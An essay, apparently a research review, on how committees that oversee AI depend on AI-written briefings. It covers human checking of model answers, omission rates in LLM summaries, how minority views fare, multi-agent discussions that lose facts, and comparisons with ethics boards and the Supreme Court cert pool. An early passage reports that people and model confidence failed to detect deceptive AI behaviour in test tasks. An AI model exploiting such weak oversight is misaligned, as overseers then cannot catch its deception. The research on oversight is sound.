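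In the same experiment, adding people's judgements to the model's barely improved accuracy. Over 952 questions, the best way of combining people with GPT-5-mini was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. On the three sets of questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Jain's method of sending people the doubtful cases therefore fails on the kind of question that a board deciding whether to release a model would care about most.

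The participants were laypeople, and experts would presumably have been right more often. The model was also weaker than current ones. Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors are not necessarily easier for overseers to find.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes people miss errors. Its 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they could decide which were wrong.

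People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Anyone can check that a number in a briefing matches the source, but it takes a specialist to notice that it is the wrong number to report. This is a good reason for a panel to divide the checking by expertise.

People also rejected fewer of the AI's figures when each rejection required them to supply the right one. They let more errors through, but their accuracy hardly changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, a committee that requires a written justification from anyone who disputes its briefing should expect fewer disputes. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference in this experiment, and neither did a bonus offer in Recchia's.

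In one experiment, the AI's first three suggestions were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how well they checked the next seven, which is not what one might expect from anchoring. People may arrive with a fixed opinion of AI that three examples can't change. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate. But four of the seven later suggestions were wrong, so scepticism was unusually useful. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, sceptics might waste a lot of effort checking correct figures.

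Checking the AI's answers against outside sources does not always correct misplaced trust either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Choosing the evidence is a judgement too

Jain's results favour evidence-only briefings, since they suggest that members would be less likely to follow the AI into its mistakes. The AI would still choose the quotations, however, and its selection seems to account for most of the improvement in that experiment. People who saw only the AI's search results did no better than people without help, while those who also saw the passages it had selected did better. A poor selection could presumably make members' judgement worse.

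Jain's raters had protections that panel members may lack. The software guaranteed that each quotation was genuine, and raters saw warnings that the evidence could still be misleading or insufficient. Most importantly, they could search the web. If the AI had missed the decisive source on a sentence, a rater had a fair chance of finding it in a few minutes. A tribunal member with a long file and several hearings in a day is less likely to find it, and someone who receives only the briefing has no way to look for it.

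No condition in the experiment tested a one-sided selection. The debate condition came closest, since one of its two outputs always argued for the wrong answer, but the opposing argument always appeared beside it. The search experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues did test one-sided summaries, which shifted attitudes even though the omitted facts were further down the same page. Those summaries were connected prose, which may persuade more than a list of quotations, but I expect a one-sided list would move people in the same direction.

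An AI can also leave out the question that people most need to consider. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a second kind of help, in which GPT-5-mini divided each task into smaller questions and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This worked well for some tasks, such as questions about a long text, but it didn't help with any of the three deception tasks. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every question carefully without considering the suspicious behavior they were supposed to detect.

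An evidence-only briefing for the hospital committee could quote the vendor's accuracy test, the figures on waiting times, the budget and two complaints from radiologists. It could quote them all exactly and give no verdict, yet include nothing from the audit annex on missed bleeds. Members who checked each quotation against the file would find no mistake. To notice the gap, they would have to ask which documents the briefing does not quote. Software can list those documents, and the list would be a useful addition to any briefing of this kind.

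### From one reader to a panel

The people in all these experiments judged alone. Several readers can cancel out each other's personal errors, but not a shift that they share. Suppose each member estimates how many brain bleeds a system misses per ten thousand scans. A member's estimate differs from the truth by a shift $b$, which the briefing causes in everyone, and by an independent personal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ members average their estimates, the expected squared error is

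$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the briefing biases every member by $b = 5$ and their independent errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$, the expected squared error is 125 for one member and 45 for the average of five. The briefing adds 25 in both cases, so its share of the error rises from a fifth to more than half. An anchoring effect that looks minor in an experiment on individuals can therefore be the main source of error in a panel.

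Jain's data suggest that people who see the same evidence still judge somewhat independently. In the round with evidence-only assistance, individuals judged about 75% of the hard sentences correctly, and majority votes about 85%. Voting could add nearly ten points only because people who had the same help made different mistakes. Nobody measured whether their mistakes would have varied as much if they had all seen the same verdict.

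The people who cast these votes never spoke to each other. Discussion could correct an anchor if a member who knows better convinces the others, or strengthen it if members or a facilitator keep repeating the same figure. In the pilot-selection experiment by Zercher and colleagues, the student teams mostly rejected their AI's bad advice after discussing it, but they did no better than teams without an AI.

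## Measurements of what AI summaries leave out

The experiments so far measured readers, but other researchers measure the text itself by comparing a summary with its source. They break the source into single facts, or into single opinions if it is a collection of people's views. Then they count how many the summary keeps and how many it alters, and identify whose facts or opinions are missing.

The hospital committee's file contained three facts in favour of the brain-scan system and three against it. Suppose an LLM turns the file into this briefing: "The system shortens the wait for urgent scans, costs less than planned and meets its accuracy target. Two incident reports describe late diagnoses."

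| Fact in the file | In the briefing |
|---|---|
| It shortens the wait for urgent scans | Kept |
| It costs less than planned | Kept |
| It met its accuracy target in the vendor's test | Altered: no mention of the vendor's test |
| Two incident reports describe late diagnoses | Kept |
| An audit annex lists missed small bleeds | Omitted |
| Logs show lower accuracy since a scanner upgrade | Omitted |

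Three of the briefing's four statements are accurate, so someone who checks only what it states would score it at 75%. Its recall, the share of the file's facts that survive intact, is 50%. Recall is also uneven between the two sides. The briefing includes all three favourable facts, though it overstates one, but omits two of the three unfavourable facts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a similar breakdown for political parties. It scores a statement by the share of a party's factions whose views the statement covers, so covering two of four factions scores 0.5.

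Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are harder to count than errors because a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to inspect. They tested for omissions indirectly by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether an LLM then assigned the same summary a lower probability. The probability should fall if the summary depends on that fact. Once they allowed for harmless rewording, the test scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

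Organisations more often ask a second LLM to judge the summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single fact. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two notes apart when the flawed one had an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was missing a fact, where 0.5 is chance. They did better if they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. If a panel's briefing has passed an AI check, that is some evidence that it is accurate but very little evidence that it is complete.

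Clinicians' notes have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In the British part of the collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A good note should leave some things out to stay short, so AI briefings shouldn't be expected to include everything either.

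### Has omission fallen?

The best figures on 2026 models come from medicine. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested LLMs on questions about patients' records and measured how many of the supporting facts verified by clinicians appeared in their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 included 78% of these facts and GPT 5.4 included 72%, so each left out about a quarter. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts that models did state were faithful to the record.

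Cheaper models mostly did worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite included only 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, included 73%, about the same as the newer GPT 5.4. The Claude models tended to write comprehensive but less concise answers, so part of Opus 4.7's lead may come from length, which can't help much in a briefing limited to two pages.

Older studies seem to show a bigger improvement, but their omission rates are not comparable with newer ones because reviewers' standards differ so much. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted something relevant. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note, and found a verified omission in 15.4%. When they gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead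 of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Different standards could therefore easily account for the whole drop from 47% to 15.4%.

So the best models now rarely invent information, but nobody has shown a clear fall in omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. Stronger models released since these tests may do better.

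Their own system learns from old clinician-written summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, then flags sentences of that kind that are missing from an AI summary. It costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary, which a hospital committee could afford for every briefing. But the method needs a collection of good human summaries to learn from, and few committees that oversee AI have one. It would also fail to flag the kinds of information that the human authors habitually left out.

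Using several models may prevent fewer omissions than one would hope. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models that appraised research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented nothing in 75 answers but omitted more than the smaller models. All four tended to omit the same information. The earlier calculation that three models would all omit the same fact less than 1% of the time was therefore probably too optimistic, because it assumed that omissions were independent.

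### Whose opinions fade

A briefing may have to summarise many people's views as well as documents, for example complaints from hundreds of patients. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to test how well LLMs do this. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and judged how well a summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for policymakers to use.

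To test 18 models on many more samples, Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model as an automated judge, using 3,600 of the human judgements. On the other 900, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose LLM reached only about 0.20. Each judgement came from one person, so there is no measure of how closely two people would have agreed, and 0.48 may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

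The check was weakest on representation, the quality that matters most here. The judge's and people's rankings of the five original models had a correlation of 0.60. With only five models, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about one time in six.

Each of the 18 models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 across the four qualities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, and levelled off beyond that.

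To test how well models represent minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than it represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with an average gap of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Fewer than a tenth of the opinions counted as minority views under both definitions. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was 0.002 or less, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the larger gaps.

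A gap of 0.08 is about the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The other gaps are roughly half that or less. The gaps show that the summaries represent minority opinions more weakly, but not how many they leave out entirely. Part of the gap may also come from the automated judge, which could give an unusually worded opinion a low score even when the summary covers it. The study included no human-written summaries, so it doesn't show whether a civil servant would have done better.

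A summary that gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it will give less space to rare views, which may be fair. That approach suits a consultation on tipping but not an oversight panel, where one person's report can be the most important item in the file, as when one nurse out of 300 saw the system miss a bleed.

### A summary that people could correct

The Habermas Machine is the main evidence that an AI can treat minority views well. It is a system of LLMs from Google DeepMind that drafts statements for a group to endorse, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The procedure has four steps:

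1. Usually five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system shows the group the drafts that win this simulated election.
3. The members rank those drafts and write private critiques of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in light of the critiques, and the members rank the new versions.

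In 75 groups, a human mediator also wrote a statement. Members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants, not professionals. They had some training and were promised a bonus, but they had no critique round. Separate raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

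To measure how minorities fared, Tessler and colleagues had software place every text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They then estimated the weight $w$ that best fits

$$\text{statement} = w \times \text{minority} + (1-w) \times \text{majority}.$$

Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after members' critiques. People preferred the revised statements to the first ones by about two to one.

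This measure shows which way a statement leans but not the reasons it contains. A statement could move from 0.29 to 0.36 by softening its conclusion and still leave out the minority's best argument. Members' own views also moved somewhat towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the weight is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any one group. The paper proposes a voting rule that would provide a guarantee. Other critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, never made consensus the goal of deliberation.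 An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that people come to understand each other's values through disagreement and direct contact, which the system replaces with private messages to a machine. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, make a broader political case against using AI to fix democratic problems.

The objection to the aim is the strongest one for oversight panels. A statement can win everyone's approval by being vague, and a vague statement about missed bleeds is useless to a committee that has to decide what to do about them. This problem is fairly easy to fix, though. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the same system highlight disagreement.

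In the Habermas Machine study, members of Tessler's groups corrected the summaries of their opinions, and the minority's views then gained weight. Participants in DeliberationBank never corrected theirs, which is the most useful difference between the two studies. An organisation could easily add a similar correction step by sending a draft briefing to the people whose evidence it summarises, such as the staff who filed the incident reports, before the panel reads it.

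### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can keep a finding but drop its conditions, as the invented briefing did with the vendor's test. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten LLMs wrote of scientific texts. It counted changes from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

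In one case, a study found that weekly doses of a diabetes drug improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them. It left out the weekly doses and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude models did so in 20% of cases or fewer. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the models to their least random output cut the odds by about three quarters.

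Peters and Chin-Yee also had a good human comparison. Experts write short summaries of medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries. Those experts write for other doctors, so a press office's summaries might have been broader.

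The definition is strict, because it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, and few readers would be misled by that alone. The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. But this kind of error is a particular problem for panels that oversee AI, because the evidence on an AI system usually concerns one version, tested on certain data in certain conditions, and the panel often has to decide whether the result holds elsewhere. If a summary changes "the system detected 94% of bleeds in the vendor's test" to "the system detects 94% of bleeds", it implies that the result does hold elsewhere.

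### Briefings by several AI agents

When a file is too long for one model, an organisation can divide it among several AI agents and have them discuss what they found. The agents then face the same problem as the student groups in the hidden-profile experiments. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups of agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

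In one task, four agents decide whether to evacuate people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up North Hill. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact looks harmless alone, but together they rule out the bridge. Two more facts do the same for the tunnel: a supply truck was heading there, and a fire now blocks the truck. An agent that judges facts one at a time could reasonably leave out any of these four facts.

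On three of the tasks, human groups did somewhat better than groups of GPT-4.1 agents, answering correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion compared with 23.3%. However, GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts (73.3% versus 60.4%). Newer or stronger models did not reliably work better in groups. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

Li and colleagues tested the agents under harsher conditions than a real briefing system needs to impose. They did not tell the agents that others might hold different facts, but an organisation that divides up a file can tell each agent exactly what the others have read. They also kept only the generated tasks on which GPT-4.1 agents with partial information nearly always chose wrongly before discussion.

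Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions among AI agents. They split 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and had GPT-5 mark the ones that could change a reader's judgement. They then distributed the facts among agents that started with opposing views. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had dropped out, depending on the model, the material and which agents could talk to each other.

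Discussion seems to cause much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all talked to each other, but only 19.2% over three rounds in which they did not interact. Specific facts disappeared more often than general ones. A mix of models from three companies still had 60% of the critical facts in the last round, compared with 36% for a mix of OpenAI models.

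"Lost" here means that no agent restated the fact in that round. The fact remains in the first-round transcript, so a briefing writer with the full record could recover it. The loss matters if the briefing draws only on the agents' final statements. Wan and colleagues tried the method on moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the agents' final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of them.

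Agents can also leave out necessary information when they report only their estimates to each other. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe two agents who must decide whether a delivery was correct. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If each reports only its own estimate, both correctly answer "50%", and nobody learns whether the delivery was correct. In their experiment on such cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave the right answer in all 60.

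An agent that reads the incident log and reports "no serious concerns" is likewise passing on an estimate. Chu and Shen also found that it can help to give the agent the question before it writes its message. When message length was tightly limited, an agent holding a long table of entries supplied the right one in all 100 cases if it knew the question, compared with 74 right answers when it sent as much of the table as would fit. A panel could send its questions to the model before the model writes the briefing, but the panel would then learn less about problems it hadn't thought to ask about.

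### When a gap changes a decision

A missing fact does harm only if it mattered and no member supplied it. Suppose a file contains $N$ relevant facts and the briefing omits a share $o$ of them. If a share $m$ of facts would each change the decision, and members supply a missing fact with probability $s$, the expected number of harmful gaps is

$$N \times o \times m \times (1-s).$$

The expected number of harmful gaps per briefing is 40 × 0.22 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.22, so about one briefing in five would have a harmful gap. This assumes 40 facts, the 22% omission rate of Claude Opus 4.7 on the medical benchmark, one decisive fact in 20, and members who supply half of what is missing. If members cannot supply any of the missing facts, the expected number doubles to 0.44. Researchers have measured the omission rate, $o$, many times, but they know much less about $m$ and $s$.

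Some evidence suggests that LLMs mostly omit minor things. The errors in GPT-4's emergency summaries scored an average of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), an LLM found 102 of the 133 issues that human assistants had listed in seven council meetings, and most of what it missed was procedural, such as announcements of closed sessions. But an overseer may want to know about a closed session. Omissions from discharge summaries look more serious. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, 6.8% of the AI summaries at a Dutch hospital scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the patient's illness.

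Importance is also hard to judge consistently. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of various details, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With a written grading guide, two models reached 0.66. A panel should therefore write down what matters to it, with examples, before the model starts the briefing.

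The value of $s$ depends on whether members know the kinds of things LLMs leave out. *DOCKET* (2026) gives a hint about what they omit. It compared LLMs' comments on proposed US regulations with people's. Procedural points made up 60% of the LLMs' claims and 16% of people's, while personal experience made up only 0.8% of the LLMs' claims. The LLMs wrote these comments from scratch, so the study doesn't show that their summaries have the same tilt. If they do, a disability member or a practising radiologist could fill many of the gaps from experience. They are much less likely to fill the gap when a summary omits something from an audit annex that nobody on the panel has opened.

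## Observation of ethics boards and courts that rely on someone else's reading

Some committees, such as research ethics boards, relied on other people's reading for decades before LLMs could do it for them. Researchers who want to study people must first send the board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, a protocol, which is the full plan of the study. The board then approves it, asks for changes or refuses. Under the Common Rule, a federal regulation, US boards must consider, among other things, whether the study keeps risks low, whether its benefits justify those risks, whether it selects people fairly and whether participants will give informed consent.

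Many boards handle long protocols with a primary-reviewer system. One or two members read the whole protocol, present it at the meeting and recommend a decision, and the rest largely depend on them. *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards, and challenges experienced by members* describes four boards in Addis Ababa, three of which work this way. At Mid Michigan College, the other members review only summary information, though they can ask for the complete documents. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells its reviewers, in *Tips for Preparing an IRB Member review* (2025), to present a straightforward study in three to five minutes. They should cover its purpose, design and main procedures in three to five sentences and must finish with a recommendation.

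Such a presentation both briefs the panel and gives the presenter's verdict. Unlike an AI briefing, it comes from someone who sits in the room, answers questions and votes. Colleagues who have worked with a cardiologist for years also know roughly what that cardiologist tends to overlook.

### What members read without a presenter

Board staff disagree about the primary reviewer system. In Relias Media's *Full review vs. a primary reviewer system*, a trade press article, Sally Mateja of Murray State University argues that all seven members of her board need all the materials, because nobody can make an informed judgement from someone else's opinion. Her board has only 10 to 12 full reviews a year. Thomas Ball, who had served under both systems, replies that sending everything to everyone overloads them all, so nobody arrives well prepared. Sullivan's *IRB review set-up* describes a meeting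 where ethics board staff debated whether assigning reviewers discourages the other members from reading the whole protocol.

When WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, began sending files to its ethics board members electronically, its staff could see which ones they opened. According to *Do IRB members read protocol review folders before meetings?* (2013), members opened one or two of the five documents they were supposed to review, and were surprised to learn this. Some were too busy, some didn't know which files mattered most, and some hadn't realised they could scroll down the page.

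If ten members each opened 30% of the documents at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them opened any given document. Real coverage would be lower because busy people probably skip the same appendices, and members may not read the files they open.

This is only one board, but it suggests that an AI briefing may replace much less reading than its critics assume. It also suggests a simpler remedy than a briefing. After WellSpan's staff told members which documents they needed to review and talked to them about what was getting in the way, most members began to open everything.

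### Who speaks

Charles Lidz and his colleagues obtained recordings of one meeting of each of 20 boards, two boards at each of ten large US medical centres. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a poster of early findings, reports that the overwhelming majority of the discussion took place between the chair and the protocol's reviewers. Other members joined in only under unusual circumstances. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) reports the same pattern at eight medical centres. Both reports seem to come from the same project, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

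Candilis and colleagues infer that smaller boards might work equally well. Federal rules require only five members, while some surveys put the average at 15 or more. I find this inference weak. If the silent members speak only when something unusual comes up, a handful of recorded meetings will include few of the cases where they matter. A smaller board would look just as good in those recordings, but it could miss a problem in an unusual protocol that only one of the missing members could have questioned.

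In the interviews, one reviewer described looking up drugs on the internet but relying on the board's oncologist to answer the harder questions. Another trusted the science of protocols that NIH had funded, since "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". In such a case the board relies on the reviewer, who relies on a funding panel that was answering a different question. An AI briefing written from the vendor's summary of its own tests would similarly put extra steps between the panel and the evidence.

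Community members, who are there to bring an outside view, provide the clearest evidence that people can still contribute when someone else presents the file. In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) found that community members were seldom primary reviewers and were less active than other members when serving as second or third reviewers. They participated much more when they had no assigned role, and then focused on what the consent form told participants. Perhaps being asked to present a technical document made them cautious, while listening to a presentation left them free to ask what a participant would ask. If so, a disability or patient representative may contribute more after hearing a good briefing than after struggling through the file.

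We can't tell from the recordings whether presenters narrowed the discussion or made it possible, because they include no similar meetings without a presenter. People who have worked under both systems offer some evidence that presenters help. Penny Clark, an administrator at a Nashville hospital, told Relias Media that a board without assigned reviewers had focused less on safety, because everyone was responsible for the packet and few people took the lead. This is one person's impression of two boards, but a panel whose members have each skimmed a different third of a file might well have the same problem.

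### Topics that someone has to raise first

Lidz's team also checked whether the boards covered the Common Rule's requirements. For each of 104 protocols, they noted whether the application dealt with a criterion adequately and, if not, whether the board discussed it. The counts below come from Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*. The last row is approximate because the article gives percentages.

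| Criterion | Adequate in the application | Inadequate, but discussed | Inadequate and not discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 22 | 65 | 17 |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 13 | 39 | 52 |
| Selecting subjects fairly | about 52 | about 21 | about 31 |

So in half of the reviews, nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits, on paper or aloud. But boards discussed informed consent in 98% of the reviews, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* adds that they asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases.

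One possible reason is that the consent form is the document every member has and can understand. In the system Ball described, members who are not reviewers receive the consent form and a summary. A lawyer on one of Lidz's boards felt unable to assess the medicine, so he or she focused on whether the form described the risks fairly. This fits the sampling model, in which facts that every member holds are the most likely to come up. But consent is also easier to improve than the balance of risk and benefit, since a board can rewrite a sentence in a few minutes. Lidz thought that boards took the benefits of research for granted.

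Committees that review animal experiments show a similar pattern, and there is some evidence about the presenter's part in it. In *Tough decisions about protocol review* (Preisig and colleagues, 2017), committee members raised pain and distress 9.4 times per protocol and study design 7.8 times, but the scientific or clinical benefit of the work only 0.5 times and alternatives to using live animals 0.3 times. Scientists, vets and outside members ranked the topics in nearly the same order, which suggests that a varied membership may not by itself produce varied concerns.

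Preisig and colleagues also cite unpublished data showing that committee members were more likely to raise a topic if the assigned reviewer or the vet had mentioned it when introducing the protocol. The association was strongest for the tough topics that committees usually neglect. They suggest that members are reluctant to be the first to bring up an awkward subject. If so, a presenter makes a difficult discussion possible by raising the subject, and may prevent it by leaving the subject out. The same would apply to a briefing, and embarrassment would not keep an LLM from questioning a senior colleague's project.

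However, the association could also arise without any influence. Some protocols raise an awkward question so plainly that the presenter and the other members all notice it. Suppose that alternatives to animals are a real issue in a fifth of protocols. In those, the presenter mentions them 60% of the time and some other member 50% of the time, each without regard to the other. In the rest, both figures are 5%. Other members would then raise alternatives in 39% of the cases where the presenter had done so, and in 9% of the cases where the presenter hadn't. The ratio of the odds is

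$$\frac{0.39/0.61}{0.09/0.91} \approx 6,$$

although nobody in this example listens to the presenter at all. The reverse problem affects silence. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a lack of discussion may simply mean that the proposal was a straightforward one. To separate the presenter's effect from the nature of the case, researchers would have to vary the presentation of the same protocol, which observers of real meetings can't do.

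The order of a presentation may matter as well as its content. In Relias Media's *Survey helps evaluate IRB's efficiency, performance*, a board member complained that reviewers gave their conclusions first, which intimidated anyone who might disagree. The reviewers were surprised, because they had only wanted to move the meeting along. This is only one comment, but it is consistent with the experiments in which groups did better when they exchanged facts before preferences. An organisation can easily move the recommendation to the end of a briefing or leave it out.

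### Precedent, and why boards differ

Boards also rely on their own earlier decisions. For *Behind Closed Doors*, the sociologist and historian Laura Stark (2011) observed three boards. She argues that they reason much as common-law judges do, treating a new protocol as similar to one they have handled before and applying the same remedy. Members notice new problems somewhat idiosyncratically, so one board may have a precedent for a problem that another has never noticed. When members disagree, the outcome depends partly on who can most persuasively claim to know the matter, for example from clinical experience.

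In Stark's account, the presenter is one of several people whose expertise the board weighs. Precedent narrows the discussion less noticeably, since a problem the board settled three years ago may not come up again. Stark finds that the records portray the board as a single actor, so a later reader can't easily tell which member's remark settled the matter.

Boards with different members and histories will probably disagree, and discussion may widen the gap between them. The best evidence comes from panels that score grant applications. Pier and colleagues (2017) had several panels discuss the same NIH applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. Talk about how to use the scoring scale played a large part in this.

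Grant panels have presenters too. Usually three scientists read an application in detail and announce their scores, and Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, describe the other members' scores as anchored to them. A simple calculation shows how such anchoring could produce both of the 2017 results. Suppose that ten members' private scores vary around an application's true merit with a standard deviation of 1, and that their errors are independent. The average of all ten varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of

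$$1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32.$$

If the other seven members adopt the average of the three presenters' scores, everyone on the panel agrees, but the panel's score now varies by $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, nearly doubling the disagreement between panels.

The presenters have read the application closely, so their scores should be better than the other members'. In this example, following the presenters beats averaging all ten private scores if the standard deviation of the presenters' scores is below about 0.48, a little under half that of the other members. That seems quite possible when the others have read only an abstract, but unlikely when they have read the whole application and know the field.

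Variation between panels is useful to an outside observer because it shows how much a decision depends on who presented the case. If one LLM wrote the briefing for every panel, the panels would probably agree with one another. This would look like improved consistency, even if the briefings all contained the same error. US policy has already moved ethics review some way in this direction, for efficiency, by requiring a single board to review each federally funded study that runs at several sites.

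### One memo for several justices

The US Supreme Court has the closest human counterpart to a common briefing. A party that loses in a lower court can petition for certiorari, which asks the Court to take the case, and the Court does so if four of the nine justices vote to hear it. The Court received 8,241 petitions in its 2007 term, according to Wikipedia's *Cert pool*. *The Revolving Door in Judicial Politics* reports that it now gives full consideration to about 80 cases a year, roughly one percent of those that reach it.

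At the US Supreme Court, each justice's law clerks used to read the petitions for that justice. Since 1973, justices who join the "cert pool" have divided the petitions among their clerks. One clerk writes a memo for all of these justices that summarises the petition and recommends whether to grant it. Kenneth Starr, a former clerk and solicitor general, complained that justices had ceded too much power to their clerks and that the Court failed to hear worthy cases that went through the pool.

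The Court rarely departs from the memos' recommendations. The legal scholar David Stras found that the pool and the Court disagreed in 1.46% of cases in the 1984 and 1985 terms and 0.86% in the 1991 and 1992 terms, according to the ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*. These figures are weak evidence of deference, because disagreement can be low simply because the Court grants few petitions. If it grants one in a hundred, a pool that recommended refusing every petition would disagree with the Court only 1% of the time, even if the justices never looked at a memo. This kind of disagreement also shrinks automatically as the Court takes fewer cases. A better measure of deference is how often the justices follow the memo on the few petitions that have a real chance of being granted.

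Wallander (2014), in *SCOTUS on Cert*, used the papers of Justice Harry Blackmun to compare the clerks' recommendations with the Court's decisions. It concluded that the recommendations influence which cases the Court takes, as does what the memos report about the views of lower-court judges, attorneys and the parties. But clerks and justices look for the same things, such as a conflict between lower courts, so they would often agree even if neither influenced the other. Howard Bashman, an appellate lawyer who read some of the memos, thought the clerks' memo pool changes little because the vast majority of petitions plainly fell short of the Court's criteria. He also thought clerks treated the closer calls much more thoroughly.

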